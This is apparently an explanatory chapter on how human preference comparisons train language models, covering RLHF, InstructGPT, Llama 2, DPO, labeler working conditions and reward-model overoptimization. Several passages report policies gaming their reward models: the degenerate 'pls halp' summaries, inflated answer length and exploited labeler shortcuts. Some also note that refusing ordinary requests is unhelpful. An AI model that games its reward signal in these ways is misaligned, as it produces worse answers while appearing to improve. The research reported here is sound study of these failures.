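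### Pushing too hard on the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust the reward model's scores. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the relationship reversed, and people tended to prefer summaries with lower scores. This is called overoptimization, training so hard against a reward model that real quality falls while the score keeps rising.

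The most heavily trained policy wrote almost the same summary for every post. Its summary of a tenant's post about a fridge that had been broken for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "pls halp". Its summary of a post by someone who wanted to take up gymnastics described a person who "stubbornly postponees" starting the hobby. Most of its summaries also contained three question marks in a row, an insult and the phrase "negatively effecting", but they still conveyed the gist of each post.

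The average of log(π/ρ), which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting model, was about 250 for this policy and 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Over a 48-token summary, 14 means that each token was about 1.3 times as probable as under the starting model. At 250, each token was about 180 times as probable, so the policy was writing text that its starting model would almost never have produced.

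The pleas for help probably arose because about two-thirds of the posts came from relationship forums, where people usually want advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The researchers tested their final reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. They made human-written summaries worse by adding "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger model did so a quarter of the time. Heavy training could easily turn a mild bias like this into "pls halp" at the end of every summary.

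### Ranking up to nine outputs

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, its base model with 175 billion parameters, and from smaller versions of it. Labelers wrote many of the first prompts because customers rarely gave direct instructions to a base model. Once an early version of InstructGPT was available, most prompts came from customers who tried it on OpenAI's website.

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers sort these customers' prompts by type. Requests to generate text, such as stories, advertisements, emails and song lyrics, made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4% and requests for ideas 11.2%. Summarization, the only task in 2020, made up 4.2%. The researchers wrote sample prompts to resemble the real ones, including a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Labelers were now judging complete stories, business emails and answers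 to history questions.

According to the published excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations, labelers were to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpful outputs used clear language, did what the user meant, and avoided rambling. In borderline cases, labelers were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The excerpt contains no advice about plot or character. Labelers ranking stories about the bear also had to guess whether the customer wanted a bedtime story, a joke or a school exercise, because they could not ask.

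OpenAI screened the contractors by testing whether they agreed with the researchers about rankings and about which texts were sensitive, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Those hired scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violence. Then they ranked all the outputs for the prompt. They could mark ties, which the researchers later dropped.

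Screening did not obviously make people more consistent. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group produced no training data, yet it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This partly answers a 2019 worry that a model might score well by learning the quirks of the people who later judge it. But the two groups came from the same vendors, so they may have shared some of those quirks.

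Ranking also saves labor. Picking the best of four outputs, as labelers did in 2019, settles three of the six possible pairs. A full ranking settles all six, and a ranking of nine outputs settles 36. In general, K outputs give K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For one prompt, the reward model's loss is the average over all of them:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where N = K(K − 1)/2

Here r is the reward model's score, the sum runs over every pair, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a labeler ranks four outputs A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. Four of the six pairs have a score gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31 each. A and D have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13. B and C have equal scores and a loss of 0.69, so this pair has the strongest effect on training. The average loss is 0.35. Dividing by N gives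 each prompt the same weight, whether the labeler ranked four outputs or nine.

The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, treating each as a separate judgment. After a single pass through the data, the reward model overfitted, meaning it memorized its training examples and became worse at predicting new choices. Each output in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so with shuffling the model was trained on the same output at up to eight separate points, much as if it had gone through the data eight times.

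Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved this. The reward model scores each of the nine outputs once, uses those scores in all 36 pairs, and is adjusted once, based on the average across the pairs. This also takes much less computation. The 36 pairs are still one person's opinion of nine texts, so they contain less information than 36 comparisons of different texts.

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. It then used reinforcement learning to train policies of three sizes against a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning made the policies worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training.

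Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included text designed to make it follow instructions.

Training had changed how the small model responded to a request, without giving it more knowledge than GPT-3. In one example, the researchers asked both large models, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, since such a sentence is likely to appear in a list of assignments. InstructGPT began the story. A labeler needs little skill to choose between an output that attempts the task and one that doesn't.

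The test prompts also gave InstructGPT an advantage, because most came from people already using an early version of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

The instructions given to labelers also had side effects. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed several factors and possibilities. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward outputs that admit uncertainty. The cautious answer was still better than GPT-3's, which said the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets.

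### Choosing a reply in the middle of a chat

Anthropic's workers made their choices during live conversations. A worker typed a message to the model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and received two replies. The worker picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could ask for help with any text-only task, and the person judging a reply was now the person who had made the request.

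Bai and colleagues gave workers little guidance about what "helpful" meant, hoping that many people's intuitions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They read some of the workers' conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and varied their topics, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select workers by how often they agreed with the researchers. Early in the project, about 20 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, supplied about 80% of the data.

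The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unusually hard to predict. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did, although it was trained only on the workers' choices. One explanation is that the model learned what those choices had in common, while individual mistakes and odd preferences partly canceled out.

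For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the gap between two replies' scores also predicted fairly accurately how often workers would choose the higher-scoring one. When the gap was 1, they chose it about 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. This held for replies like those in the training data, but the model's predictions were less accurate when both replies had high scores.

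A separate set of about 44,000 comparisons dealt with harm. Workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of two replies, which counted as the worse reply in training. Each conversation then continued from the more harmful reply, so these conversations became steadily worse, while those in the helpfulness data improved. Bai and colleagues concluded that this difference had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommended continuing from the better reply in future.

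The two goals also conflicted. A refusal is usually the safest reply to a dangerous request but a poor reply to an ordinary one. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both largely solved the problem, especially for larger models.

For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models roughly once a week and gave workers the new versions, which improved both the models and the data. The researchers also hired professional writers to write the assistant's replies in some conversations. Workers preferred the final model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because the test may not reflect real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

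The researchers had told workers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies that included web addresses, even when the addresses did not work. This was an early sign that workers were missing errors, even ones they could have caught by clicking a link.

### A million graded comparisons

Meta first paid people to write good answers for Llama 2 to imitate, and stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. When the researchers looked closely at 180 of them, they found the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people had written. They decided people's time would be better spent comparing answers.

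Each worker wrote a prompt, read two replies and picked one. The replies came from different versions of the model, and the researchers varied the randomness of the sampling. Workers then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, using the last rating also when they were unsure. The researchers used pairs rather than longer rankings to collect as many different prompts as possible.

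The comparisons had become longer as well as more numerous. Meta's replies averaged 234 tokens, almost seven times as long as the summaries in OpenAI's data, and the average conversation had about four turns. Helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines and separate reward models. The researchers dropped any comparison in which a worker had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they believed that people would also find the safer reply better.

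Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues had also asked how strongly people preferred their choice, but trained their reward models only on which output won. That is still the most common practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method. Touvron and colleagues used the grades by adding a margin m to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

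The margin is larger when the worker saw a larger difference between the replies. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen reply 1 point above the other. With a margin of 0, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3, the loss is 2.13, and the gap would have to grow to 4 points to bring it down to 0.31. The margin therefore trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of clearly different replies than between those of similar ones. Touvron and colleagues found that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different replies. According to the textbook, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models and data grew.

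The grades also show where the reward models could be trusted. The table gives the share of new comparisons in which the reward model scored the worker's chosen reply higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

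Workers also agreed with each other more often when the replies were clearly different. The low accuracy in the last column is therefore partly due to the workers' uncertainty, which no reward model could remove. Touvron and colleagues argued that the clear cases matter most for improving the model.

Workers supplied new comparisons every week, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. In the early versions, the model wrote several replies to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the chat model learned to imitate it. The third version learned only from the second version's replies, and although it was better overall, it was worse at writing rhyming poems. The skill had faded because the training data no longer included the best replies from earlier versions, not because anyone had ranked rhyming poems lower. Putting those replies back fixed the problem.

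Meta also trained its reward models on public data, including comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had released, which brought the total to about 2.9 million. In Meta's own tests with human judges, the chat models generally did better than other models that anyone could download, and about as well as some that companies kept private.

### What the work was like

The research papers describe labelers mostly as a source of data. Of the roughly 40 people who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, 19 answered an anonymous survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35. Almost all enjoyed the task, and 89% felt the pay was fair, but about a third found the work repetitive.

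The journalist Josh Dzieza (2023) found much worse conditions elsewhere in the industry. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, he interviewed more than two dozen people who do small tasks for AI companies, and he describes such workers as a growing underclass. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of the article, reports low pay, unpredictable schedules and increasingly complicated tasks. Workers had to pass exams to qualify, and automated systems then monitored their performance. Rating chatbot replies was one of many jobs, along with sorting credit-card transactions and uploading selfies with different facial expressions.

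Many workers did not know what their work was for. Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* describes most of them as gig workers for "subcontractors of subcontractors" to the well-known companies. Unlike the labelers in OpenAI's chat room, such workers could not easily ask a researcher how to handle a confusing pair of replies. Dzieza also tried the work and reported having "failed completely".

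Joe, one of the people in the article, worked in Nairobi labeling video for self-driving cars. Labeling a clip a few seconds long took eight hours and paid about $10. In 2019, according to Dzieza, Joe began training new labelers, which paid four times as much. Fifty recruits arrived every two weeks. These wages are for marking objects in video, and people who compared text may have earned different amounts.

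The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI surveyed a small team that had regular contact with the researchers, and about half of the team did not answer. Dzieza looked at a much larger workforce. How workers are paid also affects the quality of their labels, because someone paid per task earns more by reading less. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. When some models began to reply more slowly, workers pointed out that this cut their earnings, and Anthropic raised the pay.

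### Training without a reward model

By 2023, collecting comparisons was routine, but using them was still complicated. The reinforcement learning alone involved the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model and usually a fourth network that predicts future rewards. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a poor reward model can badly damage the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the policy directly on the comparisons. The method, usually called DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

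DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Written out in full, it is

π(output) = ρ(output) × exp(r/β) / Z

where ρ is again the starting model's probability and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible outputs to one prompt add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next steps. Solving for the reward gives

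r = β log(π/ρ) + β log Z

This means that any policy can be read as a reward model. The reward it implies for an output depends on how much more probable the output has become since the start of training. Nobody can calculate Z, because that would mean adding up every text the model could possibly write. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and two outputs to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the usual loss gives

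loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/ρ(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)))

The policy should increase the ratio of the chosen output's probability to its starting probability, relative to the same ratio for the rejected output. Before training, both ratios are 1, the implied chance of the labeler's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen output 20 times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the implied chance rises to 59% and the loss falls to 0.53. To reach 73%, the first ratio would have to be about 22,000 times the second. Over a 200-token reply, changing each token's probability by only about 5% could produce that difference.

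A pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round produces a large adjustment, while one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin produces a small one. The starting model's probabilities appear in the loss and serve the same purpose as the KL penalty, and β again controls how strongly they keep the policy close to that model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported that DPO matched or outperformed existing forms of RLHF in its experiments, with almost no tuning. But basic DPO, being simpler, learns only from pairs that labelers have already judged, while a policy in RLHF also learns from its own new outputs, which no labeler has seen. DPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so the policy can reduce it while making both outputs less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

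Removing the reward model did not clearly remove overoptimization either. Performance fell slightly toward the end of one DPO experiment, and the paper left open whether the drop was a form of overoptimization. A policy trained with DPO still learns from the labelers' choices, including when a labeler chose a reply because it contained a web address that nobody had clicked.

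## Why ordinary readers were good enough judges of weak models

Although labelers often disagreed and some took shortcuts, training on their choices made models much better at continuing stories, summarizing posts and following instructions. Five conditions help to explain this, though none held for every task. The models' mistakes were easy to see, and everything a reader needed to judge an output was on the page. Judging took less skill than writing. The base models already had most of the abilities that training brought out, and the labelers' random mistakes largely canceled out.

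### Mistakes that any reader could see

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to mark the errors in about 1,300 paragraphs of news text, some written by people and the rest by models including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The workers, who did not know which were which, highlighted each problem, assigned it to one of ten types and explained it. They marked more than 41,000 passages.

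The smallest GPT-2 model was so often incoherent that it had little chance to contradict itself, since a contradiction requires two clear statements. One example researchers gave of incoherence is a sentence in which Mary gives her children cheese toast but draws a map of it on her own toast. Readers need no training to prefer almost any other sentence. Larger models were less often incoherent and made fewer errors of common sense and general knowledge, though GPT-3 was no better than the larger GPT-2 models at arithmetic, grammar or staying on topic.

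GPT-3's mistakes could also take more thought to spot. When GPT-3 continued a sentence about a rumored Apple car, it described Apple hiring "Burberry's head of product design to lead the integration of software and hardware". The phrase is fluent, and a reader has to stop and ask whether someone from a fashion company could do that job. When the software always took GPT-3's most probable next word, with a penalty for repetition, workers marked about as few errors in GPT-3's paragraphs as in the human-written ones.

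Labelers choosing between outputs also need one to be clearly better than another. This happened less often than one might expect from the base models' blunders, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training.

The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how far apart the continuations' scores were. For example, if the four scores are evenly spaced 0.7 apart, the four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula gives the labelers' 38% agreement on happy continuations. Each labeler would choose the best continuation 54% of the time and the worst 7% of the time. A single choice would be unreliable, but thousands of choices together would clearly favor the better continuations.

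### Evidence on the page

In the fiction tasks, a passage and its four continuations totaled at most about 120 words, which takes about half a minute to read. The labeler had no facts to look up, because the constable and the police station were invented.

Finding every mistake takes much longer than forming a preference. The workers who marked errors for Dou and colleagues typically spent three and a half minutes on a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. They had a label, "Needs Google", for claims they could not check without a search. They used it most on text written by people, probably because real news is full of specific names and figures. Text from a model that writes more like a journalist can therefore be harder to check without a search, even if it contains fewer mistakes.

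The texts readers compared also grew longer. In Meta's first weekly batch of comparisons for Llama 2, a conversation plus one of its two replies averaged 547 tokens. By the fourteenth batch, the average was 1,008.

### Judging is often easier than writing

A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research plan, explicitly assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" here means that evaluation could take less work or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

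Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a system learning from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, while people giving feedback do not need to be good at the task. Touvron and colleagues similarly argued about Llama 2 that a model imitating labelers' answers also learns from the badly written ones, and that the skill of the best writers limits how good it can become. Labelers who compare answers can reject the bad ones and recognize a good one that none of them would have written.

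Leike and colleagues also gave an exception for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is asked whether 1,007 is prime and replies "no". A reader has to solve the problem to judge the reply. If the reply adds that 19 × 53 = 1,007, the reader can check it with one multiplication. The researchers argued that asking for an explanation usually solves this, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

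The assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it is only about relative difficulty. Checking a long proof may be easier than writing it but still too hard for most readers. Leike and colleagues expected that some tasks would be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and proposed training other AI systems to help people evaluate them.

### Abilities the base model already had

If a model has already learned grammar, history and how stories are structured, a labeler doesn't need to know how to teach it these things. Picking the better of two replies only has to make the model use what it has learned more often.

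Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a strong version of this idea in *LIMA*, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they trained a base model with 65 billion parameters to imitate 1,000 carefully chosen answers, without any preference comparisons. Most of the answers came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and 150 were responses to creative-writing prompts, including love poems and short science fiction.

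On 300 new prompts, people judged the resulting model's reply to be at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. They judged it at least as good as GPT-4's reply 43% of the time and preferred GPT-4's the other 57%. The experiment suggests that a base model needs little further training to become a passable assistant, but it doesn't show what preference comparisons would have added to this model.

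The evidence also depends on what the judges noticed. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on the same 1,000 answers and another on 1,000 solved math problems. On school math problems, the first copy was right 14.7% of the time and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the first copy's 84% of the time and the second's less than 1%. The judge was a model rather than a person, and it did prefer the specially trained copy on questions that take several steps to answer. Still, the math result shows that a judge can prefer a helpful-looking style and miss the wrong answer.

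Raghavendra and colleagues found that about 100 finetuning examples were enough to fix most errors of style and format, while reasoning kept improving with thousands more. They concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches style and format, was at best an oversimplification.

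Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score on a task:

complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches the score, given access to the model

The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a carefully written prompt, so the measure covers all three ways of adapting a model. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only learned to predict text could take megabytes or gigabytes, even though the ability was in a sense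 already there.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined the internal activity of six base models and their later versions. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell, with almost no errors, whether a statement such as "X is not Y" was true. Several base models still answered poorly when asked, and further training fixed their answers. The models also held the information needed to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but on this task further training made their answers worse on average. So even when training adds little knowledge, it can change which knowledge a model uses.

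Researchers have had a similar debate about reinforcement learning in which software, rather than a person, checks the answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 math problems that a model failed before such training and solved after it. The base model had failed when it always chose its most probable next word, but it solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. Much longer training did seem to add some reasoning ability.

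Training can also extend what a model is able to do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had never solved before and no longer solved one that it had. On 100 math problems that were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. These counts are small enough for chance to matter.

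*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance on problems slightly too hard for a model helped it solve more of them within 256 attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suited the task.

Ranking depends even more directly on what the model can already write, because labelers can only choose from the outputs they see. If a model writes a good output a quarter of the time, a set of four outputs will include at least one good one 68% of the time. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, only 0.4% of sets will. Cheerful sentences and polite answers were common enough in the base models' output for ranking to work.

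### How many votes it takes

Labelers' random mistakes matter less as their choices accumulate, and the Bradley–Terry formula shows how quickly. In the table, a vote is "right" if it goes to the output with the higher score, and labelers vote independently.

| Score gap | One vote is right | Majority of three is right | Votes needed for a 95% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 1 |
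| 2 | 88% | 96% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | about 45 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% | about 270 |

For small gaps, there is a simple approximation. Each vote's chance of being right is about one-half plus a quarter of the gap. With n votes, the share of right votes varies randomly by about 0.5/√n. To be 95% sure of the majority, the advantage over one-half must be about 1.645 times this variation:

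gap/4 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n, so n ≈ 10.8/gap²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of votes. A gap of 0.1 would take more than 1,000.

Evidence from different pairs of outputs also adds up, which matters because nobody paid for 270 opinions on each pair. Suppose a cheerful ending raises a continuation's score by 0.2. One vote on each of 270 pairs whose outputs differ mainly in this way gives about as much evidence for the effect as 270 votes on one pair. This is why a model could learn a simple preference from a few thousand noisy choices.

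### When more votes stop helping

As models improve, the gaps between their outputs can shrink. During the Llama 2 project, the share of comparisons that workers rated "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues thought this happened because workers more often had to choose between two good replies.

The best models now differ very little by this measure. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' replies, the top model scored 1527 in the week of November 16–22, 2026, and the one tied for eighteenth scored 1490, according to the Chinese news report *AI大模型周榜* (凤凰网, 2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, 37 points is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.2, so the top model would win about 55% of votes between the two. By comparison, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 in 2022 corresponds to a gap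 of 1.7. Arena's top model led second place by only 7 points, a difference that would take more than 6,000 votes to confirm with 95% confidence. These figures are averages over many prompts, and the gap on a single prompt can still be large.

More votes can make up for a small gap in quality between two texts, but not for a bias that labelers share. Suppose a preference for confident language lowers each labeler's chance of being right from 55% to 45%. The majority then becomes more likely to be wrong as more people vote. If labelers cannot see the error and nothing else sways them, each vote is a coin toss, and extra votes don't help.

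| What the labelers face | One vote is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 271 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small gap they can see | 55% | 57% | 95% |
| An error they cannot see | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A small gap and a shared bias | 45% | 43% | 5% |

This kind of bias doesn't show up in the agreement rate. Two independent labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 50.5% of the time whether each has a 55% or a 45% chance of being right. With a stronger bias, they may nearly always agree on the wrong choice. To detect the bias, someone has to compare their choices with more careful judgments, as OpenAI's researchers did using their own rankings.

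The remedies also differ. When the gap is small, the comparison needs more votes or more careful judges. When labelers share a bias, it needs different instructions or different people. When labelers can't see an error, they need more time, better evidence or expert knowledge.

### A weak model that labelers misjudged

The 2019 summarization results are strong evidence against the idea that anyone can judge a weak model. With labelers from the same company, the same GPT-2 model learned to write happy scenes but learned to copy sentences when asked to summarize. Most of the base model's summaries were inaccurate, so judging them should have been easy if only the model's weakness mattered.

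But labelers could see the errors only by comparing each summary with the original. Ziegler and colleagues cut the originals to at most 500 tokens, and the four summaries could add another 300. Together that made about 600 words, five times as much as in the fiction tasks, and a careful labeler had to go back and forth between the original and the summaries. The researchers suspected that labelers took a shortcut, which nothing in the instructions discouraged. If they did, they shared a bias that more votes would only have reinforced.

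GPT-2's weakness may have made the copying problem worse, because a copied sentence was often the best summary available. The version first trained to imitate human summaries copied far less.

The models of 2020 were also larger and began by imitating human summaries, so closer work with labelers can't alone explain why their summaries were better. Still, the results show that ordinary people with clear instructions and enough time to read could judge summaries well enough to improve a stronger model.

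## How models came to exploit labelers' shortcuts, 2022–2026

A labeler can see at once that one answer is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the person who asked, but checking whether it is correct can take several minutes. These cues often accompany good answers, so a labeler who relies on them may still choose well at first. But the reward model learns the cue from the labeler's choices, and the policy then gets higher scores by producing more of it, whether or not the answers improve. As the policy does this more, the cue becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

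### A slight preference for long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of answer length through human comparisons, the reward model and the final policy. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. In the set from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project, people had chosen the longer of two answers only 55.7% of the time. The reward model trained on those choices favored longer answers much more strongly. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. After reinforcement learning, the policy's average answer length had grown from 100 tokens to 230.

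The researchers then sorted the outputs from before and after training into groups of similar length and compared the scores within each group. If training had improved the content, scores should have risen within the groups too.

| Comparisons | Source of the choices | Longer output chosen | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after training | Share of score gain left at equal length |
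|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing answers | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Software, without human judges | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

The reward model exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer answers because length was the easiest feature to learn. It had low confidence on most of the WebGPT comparisons. Its confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes came when labelers had picked the shorter one. It predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, only about six percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

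Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored outputs only by how close they were to a target length. OpenAI models, used in place of human judges, preferred the length-trained policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length-only training did, yet won just 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty had discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to write fuller descriptions to reach the target length.

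None of their corrections worked on all three datasets. On Stack, they removed comparisons until longer and shorter outputs won equally often. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. The same correction left the WebGPT reward model barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the scores still followed length closely, and the outputs got worse. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, but those answers won only 45% of comparisons with the longer ones.

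Length can be a fair sign of quality. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule that favors the longer reply. The rule matched about 52% of workers' choices in Anthropic's chat comparisons but almost 70% in MT-Bench, where most of the judges were graduate students. MT-Bench compares six models of differing ability, including GPT-4, so the longer answer may often have been the better one. A reward model that ignores length entirely would lose that information.

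### How far a policy can go before it gets worse

The 2020 summarization project had shown real quality rising and then falling as training continued. Researchers would have needed an enormous number of human judgments to measure the curve precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They used up to 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

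They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy doesn't change but writes n outputs, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different formula in each case:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the average of log(π/ρ), which measures how far outputs have moved from the starting model. The final summarization policy of 2020 had a d of about 3.7, and the policy that wrote "pls halp" had a d of about 16. The constant α describes how fast the real gain grows at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it.

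For best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n, the number of outputs, because the average of log(π/ρ) is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Outputs to choose from | d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which it returns to zero. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), about 37% of the distance at which it returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

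Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could improve for longer before getting worse. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy started with a higher score and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

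The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty got no higher gold score than one trained without it. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The reinforcement learning formula also suggests why fresh comparisons help. If researchers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, that gain is βd, so four rounds would more than double it. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and did not test it.

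*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent quality from declining and may have made the decline worse.

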